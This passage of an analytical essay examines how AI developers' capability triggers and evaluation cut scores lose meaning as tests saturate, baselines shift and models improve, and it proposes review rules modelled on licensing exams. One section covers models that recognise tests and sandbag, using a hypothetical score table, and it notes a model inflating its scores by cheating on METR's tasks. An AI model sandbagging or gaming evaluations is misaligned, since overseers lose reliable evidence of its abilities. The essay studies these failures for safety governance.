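| Time Horizon 1.1 to a suite with much longer tasks | Models run on both, if METR does so, and human times | Below 16 hours only |
| Checkable tasks to tasks that need judgment | Little beyond the same models having taken both | No; set a new cut |
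| One edition of Epoch's index to the next | Overlapping results on many benchmarks | For a general warning, if all scores come from one edition |
| Epoch's index to a time horizon | A correlation among past models | No |
| One version of an averaged index to another | Any models scored on both | No |
| A reference model on a new test | Both models taking the same test | To clear a model that scores well below it |

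The size of the margin depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the example with the three-hour cut, the two conversions gave 221 and 247 minutes. A cautious developer would set the cut at 221 or lower, and would treat GPT-5's 214 as too close to the cut to tell which side it is on. In a January 2026 note, one of the main researchers on METR's time horizon work wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). That warning applies even more to converted cuts than to the original ones.

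The developer also has to run the old and new tests side by side while the old one can still measure models near the cut score. Once the leading models have saturated the old test, only weaker models, far from the cut, can link the two versions. When METR began using its next suite, its first could no longer measure Opus 4.5 precisely. The estimate was 289 minutes, with an upper confidence limit more than four times as high.

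## Does a trigger keep its meaning when the models and their users change?

The capability level that sets off a trigger can change even when a developer links its old and new evaluations well. Many capability thresholds are relative, meaning that they depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it. As people become able to do more without the model, a model must be more capable to reach the same threshold.

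The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all six companies' frameworks contain a version of the same threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use these weapons, compared with the other resources they have. The companies differ over which other resources to count.

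### What each developer compares its models with

For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same baseline. If OpenAI's rewrite of the older document adopts a later baseline year and the governance framework keeps 2021, the same model could cross the threshold in one document but not the other.

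OpenAI measures automated AI research against the pace of progress in 2024. One version of its Critical threshold is a model that, for several months, lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of 20).

Anthropic ties its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to 2023. According to a footnote, the specialist the model replaces is someone a team would have to recruit in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In 2025, for a different threshold, on weapons made by people with basic training, Anthropic compared its models with "2023-level online resources". That phrase left it unclear whether the comparison group had a chatbot. The current version of that threshold is only whether a model can "significantly help" such people, with no reference year.

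Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, according to the framework text that METR quotes. This resembles OpenAI's 2021 baseline but is not tied to a date. If laboratory equipment became cheaper and easier to use, novices could do more without AI, so Google DeepMind's baseline would rise while OpenAI's stayed the same.

Meta's earlier framework, which METR also quotes, based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta now asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old wording, a model that matched a competitor's dangerous ability might not have crossed the threshold, because only one model can uniquely enable a scenario. Meta also covers only outcomes that are "net new," meaning that people could not already bring them about. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for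 Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the earlier version of this test counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. The current version assumes that people have no general-purpose AI.

The old phrase, "uniquely enable", remains only in the definition of Meta's highest level, Critical. A model reaches that level if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If another company had an equally dangerous model, and neither model could be made safe to release, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing unique and belongs one level down, at High, where the framework restricts release but not further development.

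| Developer | What it compares the model with | Does the baseline rise as other AI models spread? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology) | Tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | Best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | No, though other technology can raise it |
| Meta, earlier | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Meta, now | A world without general-purpose AI | No, except for "uniquely enable" |
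| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Yes |

### How a moving baseline lets the trigger recede

Suppose that 5 percent of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021. A developer decides that a model crosses its threshold if it raises this share by at least 10 percentage points. Companies then release four models. Each raises the share by 6 points over the one before it and soon becomes available to everyone.

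| Model | Novices who succeed with it | Trigger with a fixed baseline | Trigger with a moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| Third | 23% | 15% | 27% |
| Fourth | 29% | 15% | 33% |

The second model and every later one cross the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but none does if the baseline moves, although nearly six times as many novices succeed with the fourth model as succeeded in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep." A licensing board would get the same effect if it set its cut score a fixed distance above the average candidate's score.

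The best argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a release changes. If anyone can download a model that lets 23 percent of novices succeed, withholding one that lets 24 percent succeed protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer that never adjusts its baseline may fall behind less careful competitors, and may be unable to keep its standard without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline fixed in 2021 does not reflect those changes.

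The argument works only if attackers can use the other model. Suppose the third model in the example refused nearly all dangerous requests. Attackers would then still rely on the second model, with its 17 percent. The fourth model would add 12 points to that, enough to cross the threshold even with a moving baseline. A developer is therefore too lenient if it counts every competitor's model in the baseline, however well protected. A moving baseline also lets the least careful company loosen everyone else's standard, because one unprotected release raises the baseline.

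Once models have passed a fixed baseline, the trigger no longer distinguishes between them, and the developer needs a higher threshold to tell which ones call for still stronger safeguards. The safeguards the developer has already adopted stay in place.

Some developers fix the baseline for the threshold but let the required safeguards depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google may lower its security levels for a model that is not meaningfully different from widely available models that have caused no demonstrated harm.

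This seems better than moving the baseline, because OpenAI has to decide to loosen its safeguards and say so, while a moving trigger gets harder to reach without anyone deciding anything. But "more protective than the competitor" is easy to satisfy if the competitor has no safeguards, and two companies with the same rule could each cite the other as a reason to loosen its own safeguards.

### Measuring against a world that has gone

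A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure against as it gets older. To compare a new model with the tools of 2021, researchers need people who work without AI. They would have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now show, and they could not remove what participants had already learned from chatbots. A baseline of 2023 models is easier to reproduce, but only while those models can still be run.

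The size of the increase that counts is also uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers describe the help a model gives as "significant," "meaningful" or "material," and must judge for themselves how much that is. Their choice can matter as much as the baseline. If the developer in the example had required 5 points instead of 10, every model would have crossed the threshold under either baseline.

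### When a new kind of model takes an old test

Exam boards expect the score conversion between two forms of an exam to be the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data. AI evaluations can easily fail this requirement because the models work in different ways. An ordinary chat model answers straight away, whereas a reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before answering. An agent can also search for information, run code and correct its own mistakes.

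Suppose a developer wants to know whether models can work out why a laboratory experiment failed. Testing this directly is expensive, so it uses a cheap quiz on laboratory knowledge instead. Chat models that score 80 percent on the quiz solve about 30 percent of the troubleshooting problems. The developer's threshold is solving 50 percent of the problems, which it estimates corresponds to a quiz score of 90 percent, so it sets the evaluation cut there. A reasoning model with the same knowledge then scores 80 percent on the quiz but solves 60 percent of the problems. It is above the threshold but below the cut, although neither has changed.

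METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 gives some evidence of this, since it shortened the horizons of the two early GPT-4 models and lengthened those of the newer ones. A developer that used the early chat models to convert its cut score to the new scale would have lowered it, and one that used the newer models would have raised it. The kind of model may not be the only reason, because GPT-4's horizons were only a few minutes long, and the two sets of tasks may differ more at such short lengths.

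Recent models can differ from one another as well, as Opus 4.6's unusual dependence on METR's public tasks showed.

One reason to expect such changes, according to OpenAI, is that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less additional training than before. A developer that retests only after a large increase in training could therefore miss a change in the kind of model. OpenAI's approach is to run automated evaluations often and check them with occasional "deeper dives." In the quiz example, the developer would also give the reasoning model the troubleshooting problems, and would see that a quiz score of 80 no longer meant what it had for chat models. This check is most useful on the first model of a new kind, before the developer has relied on the old cut score to clear several more.

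### The same weights with better tools

An AI system can improve while the model's weights stay the same, because the model can get better tools, more attempts or more time to work. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of attempts and can recognize a correct answer, five independent attempts give it a 67 percent chance of solving it. Changing only the harness can also matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

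The gap between a model's test result and its real ability can widen after release, as users find better ways to work with it. A nurse may also improve after passing the licensing exam, but that makes the pass more justified, whereas a model's improvement can undermine its clearance.

Developers have to decide when a better-equipped model counts as a new test-taker. Meta presumes that small changes, such as minor tool additions, leave a model's risk level the same. It calls for a new report when changes to a released model materially increase its abilities in a dangerous area. This rule avoids constant retesting, but, as with the moving baseline, several small changes could add up to a large one without any of them counting as material.

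### Models that recognize a test

Some models may be able to tell that they are taking a test. Meta lists this ability as a danger in itself and describes a scenario in which test results consistently fail to predict behavior in use. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always be able to show its models are safe from sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

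Recognizing a test makes a model's score misleading only if the model also behaves differently, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). The table shows three hypothetical generations of a model that fails half of the tasks it recognizes as tests and could otherwise have solved. Each generation is more capable and better at recognizing tests than the last.

| Generation | Tasks it can solve | Tasks it recognizes as tests | Measured score |
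|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Second | 55% | 40% | 44% |
| Third | 70% | 80% | 42% |

The score barely changes while the real ability rises by 30 points. If the evaluation cut were 50, both later generations would score below it. Running the test more often would not help, because every run has the same bias. Exam programs face a similar problem when all their anchor questions leak at once.

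OpenAI names two possible responses to sandbagging: testing in a way that overcomes it, or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. In the table, a developer that thought the third generation might be losing 40 percent of its score could divide 42 by 0.6 and get 70. This is equivalent to lowering the cut from 50 to 30, but the 40 percent is difficult to estimate.

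Models can also inflate their scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by cheating on METR's tasks. A model that tries to score highly by any means will look more capable than it is, unless the evaluator notices. Developers therefore need to know how a model behaved during a test as well as its score, because the score may be too high or too low.

### The novice is part of the test

Whether a model reaches a threshold for helping novices depends on the novices as well as the model. A beginner might be unable to follow excellent advice, or might get what they need from mediocre advice. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by running an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies well suited to showing whether an AI system can help non-experts troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

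Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this kind in February 2026. In it, 153 novices worked in a laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

These percentages correspond to four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 640 participants.

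Few people finished because the sequence was so hard. A test that nearly everyone fails separates people as poorly as a saturated test, which nearly everyone passes. AI could have helped people get through more of the steps without changing the number who finished.

The trial is still better evidence about novices than a quiz given to a model, because it includes the hands-on work. But it tests only part of what a threshold describes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that someone would also need access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the path to a weapon and can't definitively predict misuse.

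### How long a trial result lasts

Hong and colleagues' result was about half a year behind the leading models when it appeared. Those models' time horizons more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, though their help with laboratory work may not have improved at the same rate. Still, a developer could hardly use the trial alone to clear a 2026 model. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a similar trial with newer models.

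Novices change as well. People who have used AI for years may ask better questions and spot wrong answers sooner, which would make a model more useful to them. They may also be worse at working without AI. Either change would widen the gap between the groups with and without AI in a new trial, even if the researchers used the same models.

How long a trial remains useful depends on what it found. If novices did much better with a mid-2025 model, a developer could reasonably presume that a stronger model would help them at least as much, so the result would remain useful for years. A finding of no benefit supports decisions only about the models in the trial and weaker ones, and it starts to become outdated when a clearly better model or set of tools comes out.

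The evidence a developer needs also depends on the decision it is making. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against helping people with basic training make chemical and biological weapons, and it needs no new trial to justify doing so. A developer that wanted to remove such protections would need much stronger evidence than nine successes among 153 people.

A developer could check whether the trial's result still applies to its own new model by giving that model and the trial's models the same laboratory troubleshooting problems. The trial would still be relevant if the new model did no better with equally good tools. If it did better, the trial would be out of date, and the developer would need new participants to find out how much more a novice could do with it.

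## How often should AI capability triggers be re-justified?

NCSBN can leave three years between reviews because nursing changes slowly. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much AI models change in the same time. If horizons double every D months, then over t months they grow by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/D)

If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six months and 8 in a year. Over three years they would grow by a factor of 512, if the trend lasted that long.

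### How fast models are changing

Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR estimates 196 days for the whole series since 2019, using either the first task suite or Time Horizon 1.1. These two estimates are not independent, because both use the old measurements of the earliest models. For models since 2024 only, METR's January estimate was 89 days. Faisal cites a figure of 3.6 months from METR's November update.

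| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days (whole series) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

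The trend also describes tasks that a computer can check, and work inside a company may follow a different trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve is fitted to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

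That agrees with Naam, who argues that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But two success rates are too few to fit a curve reliably. If the October rate on the longer tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 24 minutes. On its own tasks, METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent. A trigger that depends on reliable work may therefore go out of date more slowly than one that depends on occasional success, but the evidence is limited.

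The pace of progress can also change. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate was very uncertain. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If a developer like Anthropic had chosen a six-month review interval under the old pace, the progress it used to make between reviews would now take about three months, with a range of about two to four and a half months given that uncertainty.

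### How long a developer can wait

The safe interval between tests depends on how far the evaluation cut lies below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a model that can do 40-hour projects, the cut is a horizon of 10 hours, and the developer needs three months to put stronger safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the cut on one test, and the developer learns that its successors have passed it only at the next. The longest safe interval is then:

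interval = D × log2(threshold / cut) - time needed for safeguards

With a four-month doubling time, this gives 4 × 2 - 3, or five months. A doubling time of 196 days gives about ten months, and one of 89 days gives a little under three. A six-month schedule would therefore be safe only at the slowest rate in the table. A developer that wants to test less often has to set its cut lower.

This calculation is about testing models. The threshold itself doesn't go out of date at the same speed, because a 40-hour project doesn't become more or less dangerous when models get better at it. The case for the threshold changes when there is a change in attackers, defenses or experts' understanding of the danger.

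### What could set off a review

Most frameworks, and the laws that cover them, schedule reviews at fixed intervals, usually yearly. As with exams, this means a review can start without anyone having to admit that something is wrong. But a lot can change between reviews. By thezvi's account, the published estimate of Anthropic's speedup went from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in six weeks.

Some developers add a backup for sudden jumps. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, according to the policy text that METR quotes. If performance grew as fast as METR's horizons, a sixfold increase would take more than ten months. The backup would prompt an early evaluation only if the doubling time fell to about five weeks. Its threshold needs to be not far above the growth the developer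 expects within one interval, which is about 1.7 times per quarter at a four-month doubling time.

Reviewing triggers at every major release seems more responsive. Google DeepMind already assesses risk when it first releases a model and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities. Judging by METR's log of measurements, such reviews could come about every two months, since METR added five OpenAI models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026. Each METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has listed three recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, for which it had no time horizon.

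A release is a sensible time to test a model but a bad time to reconsider the threshold, because the developer has already paid for the model, wants to sell it, and so has the most to gain from a lenient threshold. Reviews tied to releases also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the three that Anthropic trained between July and October.

A third approach is to name the events that call for a review. California's law pushes developers toward this by requiring their frameworks to describe how they will be revisited and updated, "including any criteria that trigger updates." G42, for example, will define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches one of its existing ones.

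Saturation is the easiest event to recognize, but by then it is too late to start on a replacement. METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues published their update on November 20. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would have tripled in between. That update came ten months after Time Horizon 1.1. If a developer needs ten months to build a new suite and the old one is reliable up to 16 hours, then at the same doubling time the developer has to start when the best model has a horizon of just under three hours. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was already past that point on the Time Horizon 1.1 scale, which did not exist at the time.

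Other events are harder to define. A developer can usually argue that an incident was minor, or that a new kind of attack fits its existing threat model. One remedy is to use events that others announce, such as an evaluator's warning that its test no longer works, a new law, or an incident that a regulator has confirmed.

The last option is a standing outside body. Anthropic has committed to hosting third-party evaluators inside the company. ETV Bharat quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish as arguing that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. According to GovAI, Anthropic thinks broader outside review of its Risk Reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. GovAI responds that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them. thezvi goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full version of METR's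 study.

METR's study shows what such a body could add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's August report, which gave a central estimate of the speedup just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two overall. The public version put the speedup below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a point that only a reader of both versions could have made.

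The study also shows how slow outside review can be. The researchers spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 people and writing about 100 pages, and their view of what might hold back progress changed several times as they received more detail. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 11 weeks. An outside body could hardly carry out a review like this for every release, but it could do one each year.

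The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to review their thresholds periodically and would like them to harmonize their practices, but it recommends no interval in its report. OpenAI wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. These indicators would give reviewers evidence between meetings, much as NCSBN's annual survey does, though publishing them would not itself be a review.

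### Moving the line as the model reaches it

The main objection to frequent review is that it gives a developer more chances to raise the cut just as its model is about to reach it. Suppose horizons double every four months. If a developer raises its cut by 19 percent every month, its best model never reaches it. Each increase could pass for a technical correction, because the uncertainty in a strong model's horizon is far larger than 19 percent. A developer that reviewed its cut once a year would have to raise it eightfold to get the same result, and outsiders would notice.

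The worry is understandable given Anthropic's record, though that record doesn't prove bad faith. In February 2026 it dropped a threshold that it was finding hard to show its models hadn't reached, and it reworded others in April, May and July without changing its tests. Exam boards, by contrast, constantly replace their questions but seldom change the standard.

The July change is the most awkward because it narrowed the threshold for automated research in the same month that, METR later judged, Anthropic's models may already have crossed it. The change excluded merely steady progress, which probably made no difference to METR's conclusion because Anthropic's progress was speeding up, but outsiders could not have checked that in July.

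GovAI describes a related incentive, which Anthropic gave as a reason for rewriting its policy. When crossing a threshold leads to expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. Frequent review gives the company another way to avoid these consequences, because it can rewrite the threshold without making a false declaration.

The people who approve changes are mostly insiders. At G42, a governance board proposes them and the company's leadership approves them. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates to its framework. Magic's policy is stricter and requires board approval, with input from outside security and AI safety advisers, before the company raises its trigger. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, and California gives companies 30 days to justify a change. Neither rule stops a company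 from applying a new trigger to the model that prompted the change.

Licensing boards carry the cut score over to each new exam form and convene a separate panel, less often, to reconsider the standard itself. An AI developer could likewise change its evaluations as often as it needs to, provided it carries the standard over, and reconsider the threshold only on fixed dates. The rules below extend exam practice by analogy and don't come from any developer's framework.

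Reconsidering the threshold once a year seems reasonable. It fits the yearly reviews that the EU Code and California already require, and leaves time for a study as long as METR's. People with no stake in the answer should make the decision, and they should publish their reasons even if they change nothing. Such people are harder to find in AI than in nursing, where thousands of nurses have no connection to the exam. An evaluator that depends on a company to invite it back, for example, has a small stake in the answer.

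A looser threshold should apply only to models whose training begins after the decision is public. Saying "future models" is too vague, because a developer could hold back a finished model for a month and call it a future one. A stricter threshold can also apply to models already on sale. Exam boards let earlier passes stand because candidates earned them, but that reason doesn't apply to models.

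Developers will also find ambiguities between review dates, as Anthropic did with the word "doubling." The company can adopt the stricter reading until the next review, so that the wording doesn't stay unclear for a year.

These rules make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it, so thresholds could become steadily stricter over time, as critics say cut scores do in licensing exams. The yearly review limits this, as long as the panel is as free to loosen the threshold as to tighten it. A threshold that starts out too strict would still leave the developer with unnecessary safeguards for up to a year.

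### When nothing links the old test to the new

The separation works only if somebody can carry the standard over to the new test. Without a sound link between the two tests, as when a test of judgment replaces a test of coding, somebody has to decide from scratch what score on the new test shows that a model has reached the threshold.

Choosing the cut score on a new test can loosen a standard without changing its wording. Suppose the threshold is a model that can replace a junior researcher, and the new test has 50 tasks that need judgment. A cut of 30 tasks or 40 could fit that description, but a model that solves 35 would reach the threshold only under the lower cut. The choice matters as much as rewriting the threshold would, so it needs the same protections, including outside judges and published reasons.

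The judges still answer a narrower question than they would in a full re-justification. They estimate how a model that only just meets the description would do on each task, as an Angoff panel does for a minimally competent candidate, but they don't ask whether the description sets the right level of capability. Using two panels that work separately would show how much the estimates depend on the choice of judges.

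The developer also needs a rule for the time before the judges report. If the old test still works, its cut should stay in force. If the old test has saturated, the cautious course is to assume the model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. That assumption would give the developer a strong reason to have the next test ready in time.

If a threshold's description is so vague that even careful panels would imagine very different models, there is no fixed standard to carry over. The panel then has to clarify the threshold while setting the cut, so the two steps are no longer separate. In that case the developer should treat the whole exercise as a re-justification, and any loosening should apply only to models not yet in training.

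### One trigger over eighteen months

An invented example shows how these rules would work together. A developer sets its capability threshold at completing a 40-hour research engineering project without help. The cut score is a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, measured on a task suite that is reliable up to 16 hours. The developer's best model starts with a horizon of 1.5 hours, and horizons double every four months.

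| Month | Best model | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 hours | The evaluator repairs and enlarges the suite | Link |
| 6 | 4.2 hours | Scheduled check finds nothing wrong | None to the trigger; work starts on tests of judgment |
| 9 | 7.1 hours | A new suite adds tasks that need judgment | New evaluation cut |
| 11 | 10 hours | The best model reaches the old cut | Stronger safeguards; no change to the trigger |
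| 12 | 12 hours | Yearly date | Re-justification |
| 14 | 17 hours | Many copies of an older model cause damage together | Early re-justification |
| 16 | 24 hours | A new law puts the same danger at 20 hours | Stricter threshold and new evaluation cut |

In month 3, the evaluator runs four older models on both versions, and their horizons are 20 percent longer on the new one. A direct conversion would move the cut from 10 hours to 12. But the strongest of these models has a horizon of only 2.5 hours, so the developer would be extrapolating to a level four times higher. The developer leaves the cut at 10 hours until the evaluator has run a model near that level on both versions. If 12 turns out to be right, keeping the cut at 10 will have triggered the safeguards about a month early.

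The judgment tasks in the suite that arrives in month 9 have no link to the old suite, so an outside panel starts work on a new cut. In month 11 the best model reaches 10 hours on the old suite but solves few of the judgment tasks. The developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that the model is nowhere near replacing an engineer for a week. The developer still has to add the safeguards, because it agreed in advance that the old cut would apply until the panel had finished and the yearly review had accepted the new one.

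In month 12, a panel with no stake in the company reviews whether the threshold should stay at a 40-hour project. If it concludes that better monitoring justifies 60 hours, the current model and any already in training stay under the old threshold, so the developer gains nothing right away. The panel publishes its reasons even if it keeps the threshold at 40 hours.

The damage in month 14 comes from a model with a five-hour horizon, which the developer had cleared for release long before. Several hundred copies divided up a job that no single copy could have done. Neither a link nor a new cut would fix the threshold, because it assumed one model working alone. The panel meets early and rewrites the threshold to cover groups of copies, and the developer applies the stricter version to the older model and to new ones.

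The law in month 16 halves the threshold to 20 hours for a single model. The developer adopts the stricter figure without waiting for its panel. If it leaves the cut at 10 hours, its margin shrinks from fourfold to twofold, and because safeguards take three months, it would have to test every month. Lowering the cut to 5 hours restores the five-month interval. The best model is already above both cuts and has had its safeguards since month 14, so the new cut affects only weaker models.

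All these dates assume that horizons double every four months. If they doubled every 89 days, the best model would reach the 10-hour cut in month 8, before the new suite arrived, and the 40-hour threshold in month 14, when the panel would still be working on the incident. If they doubled every 196 days, it would reach the cut near the end of month 18 and the threshold a year later.
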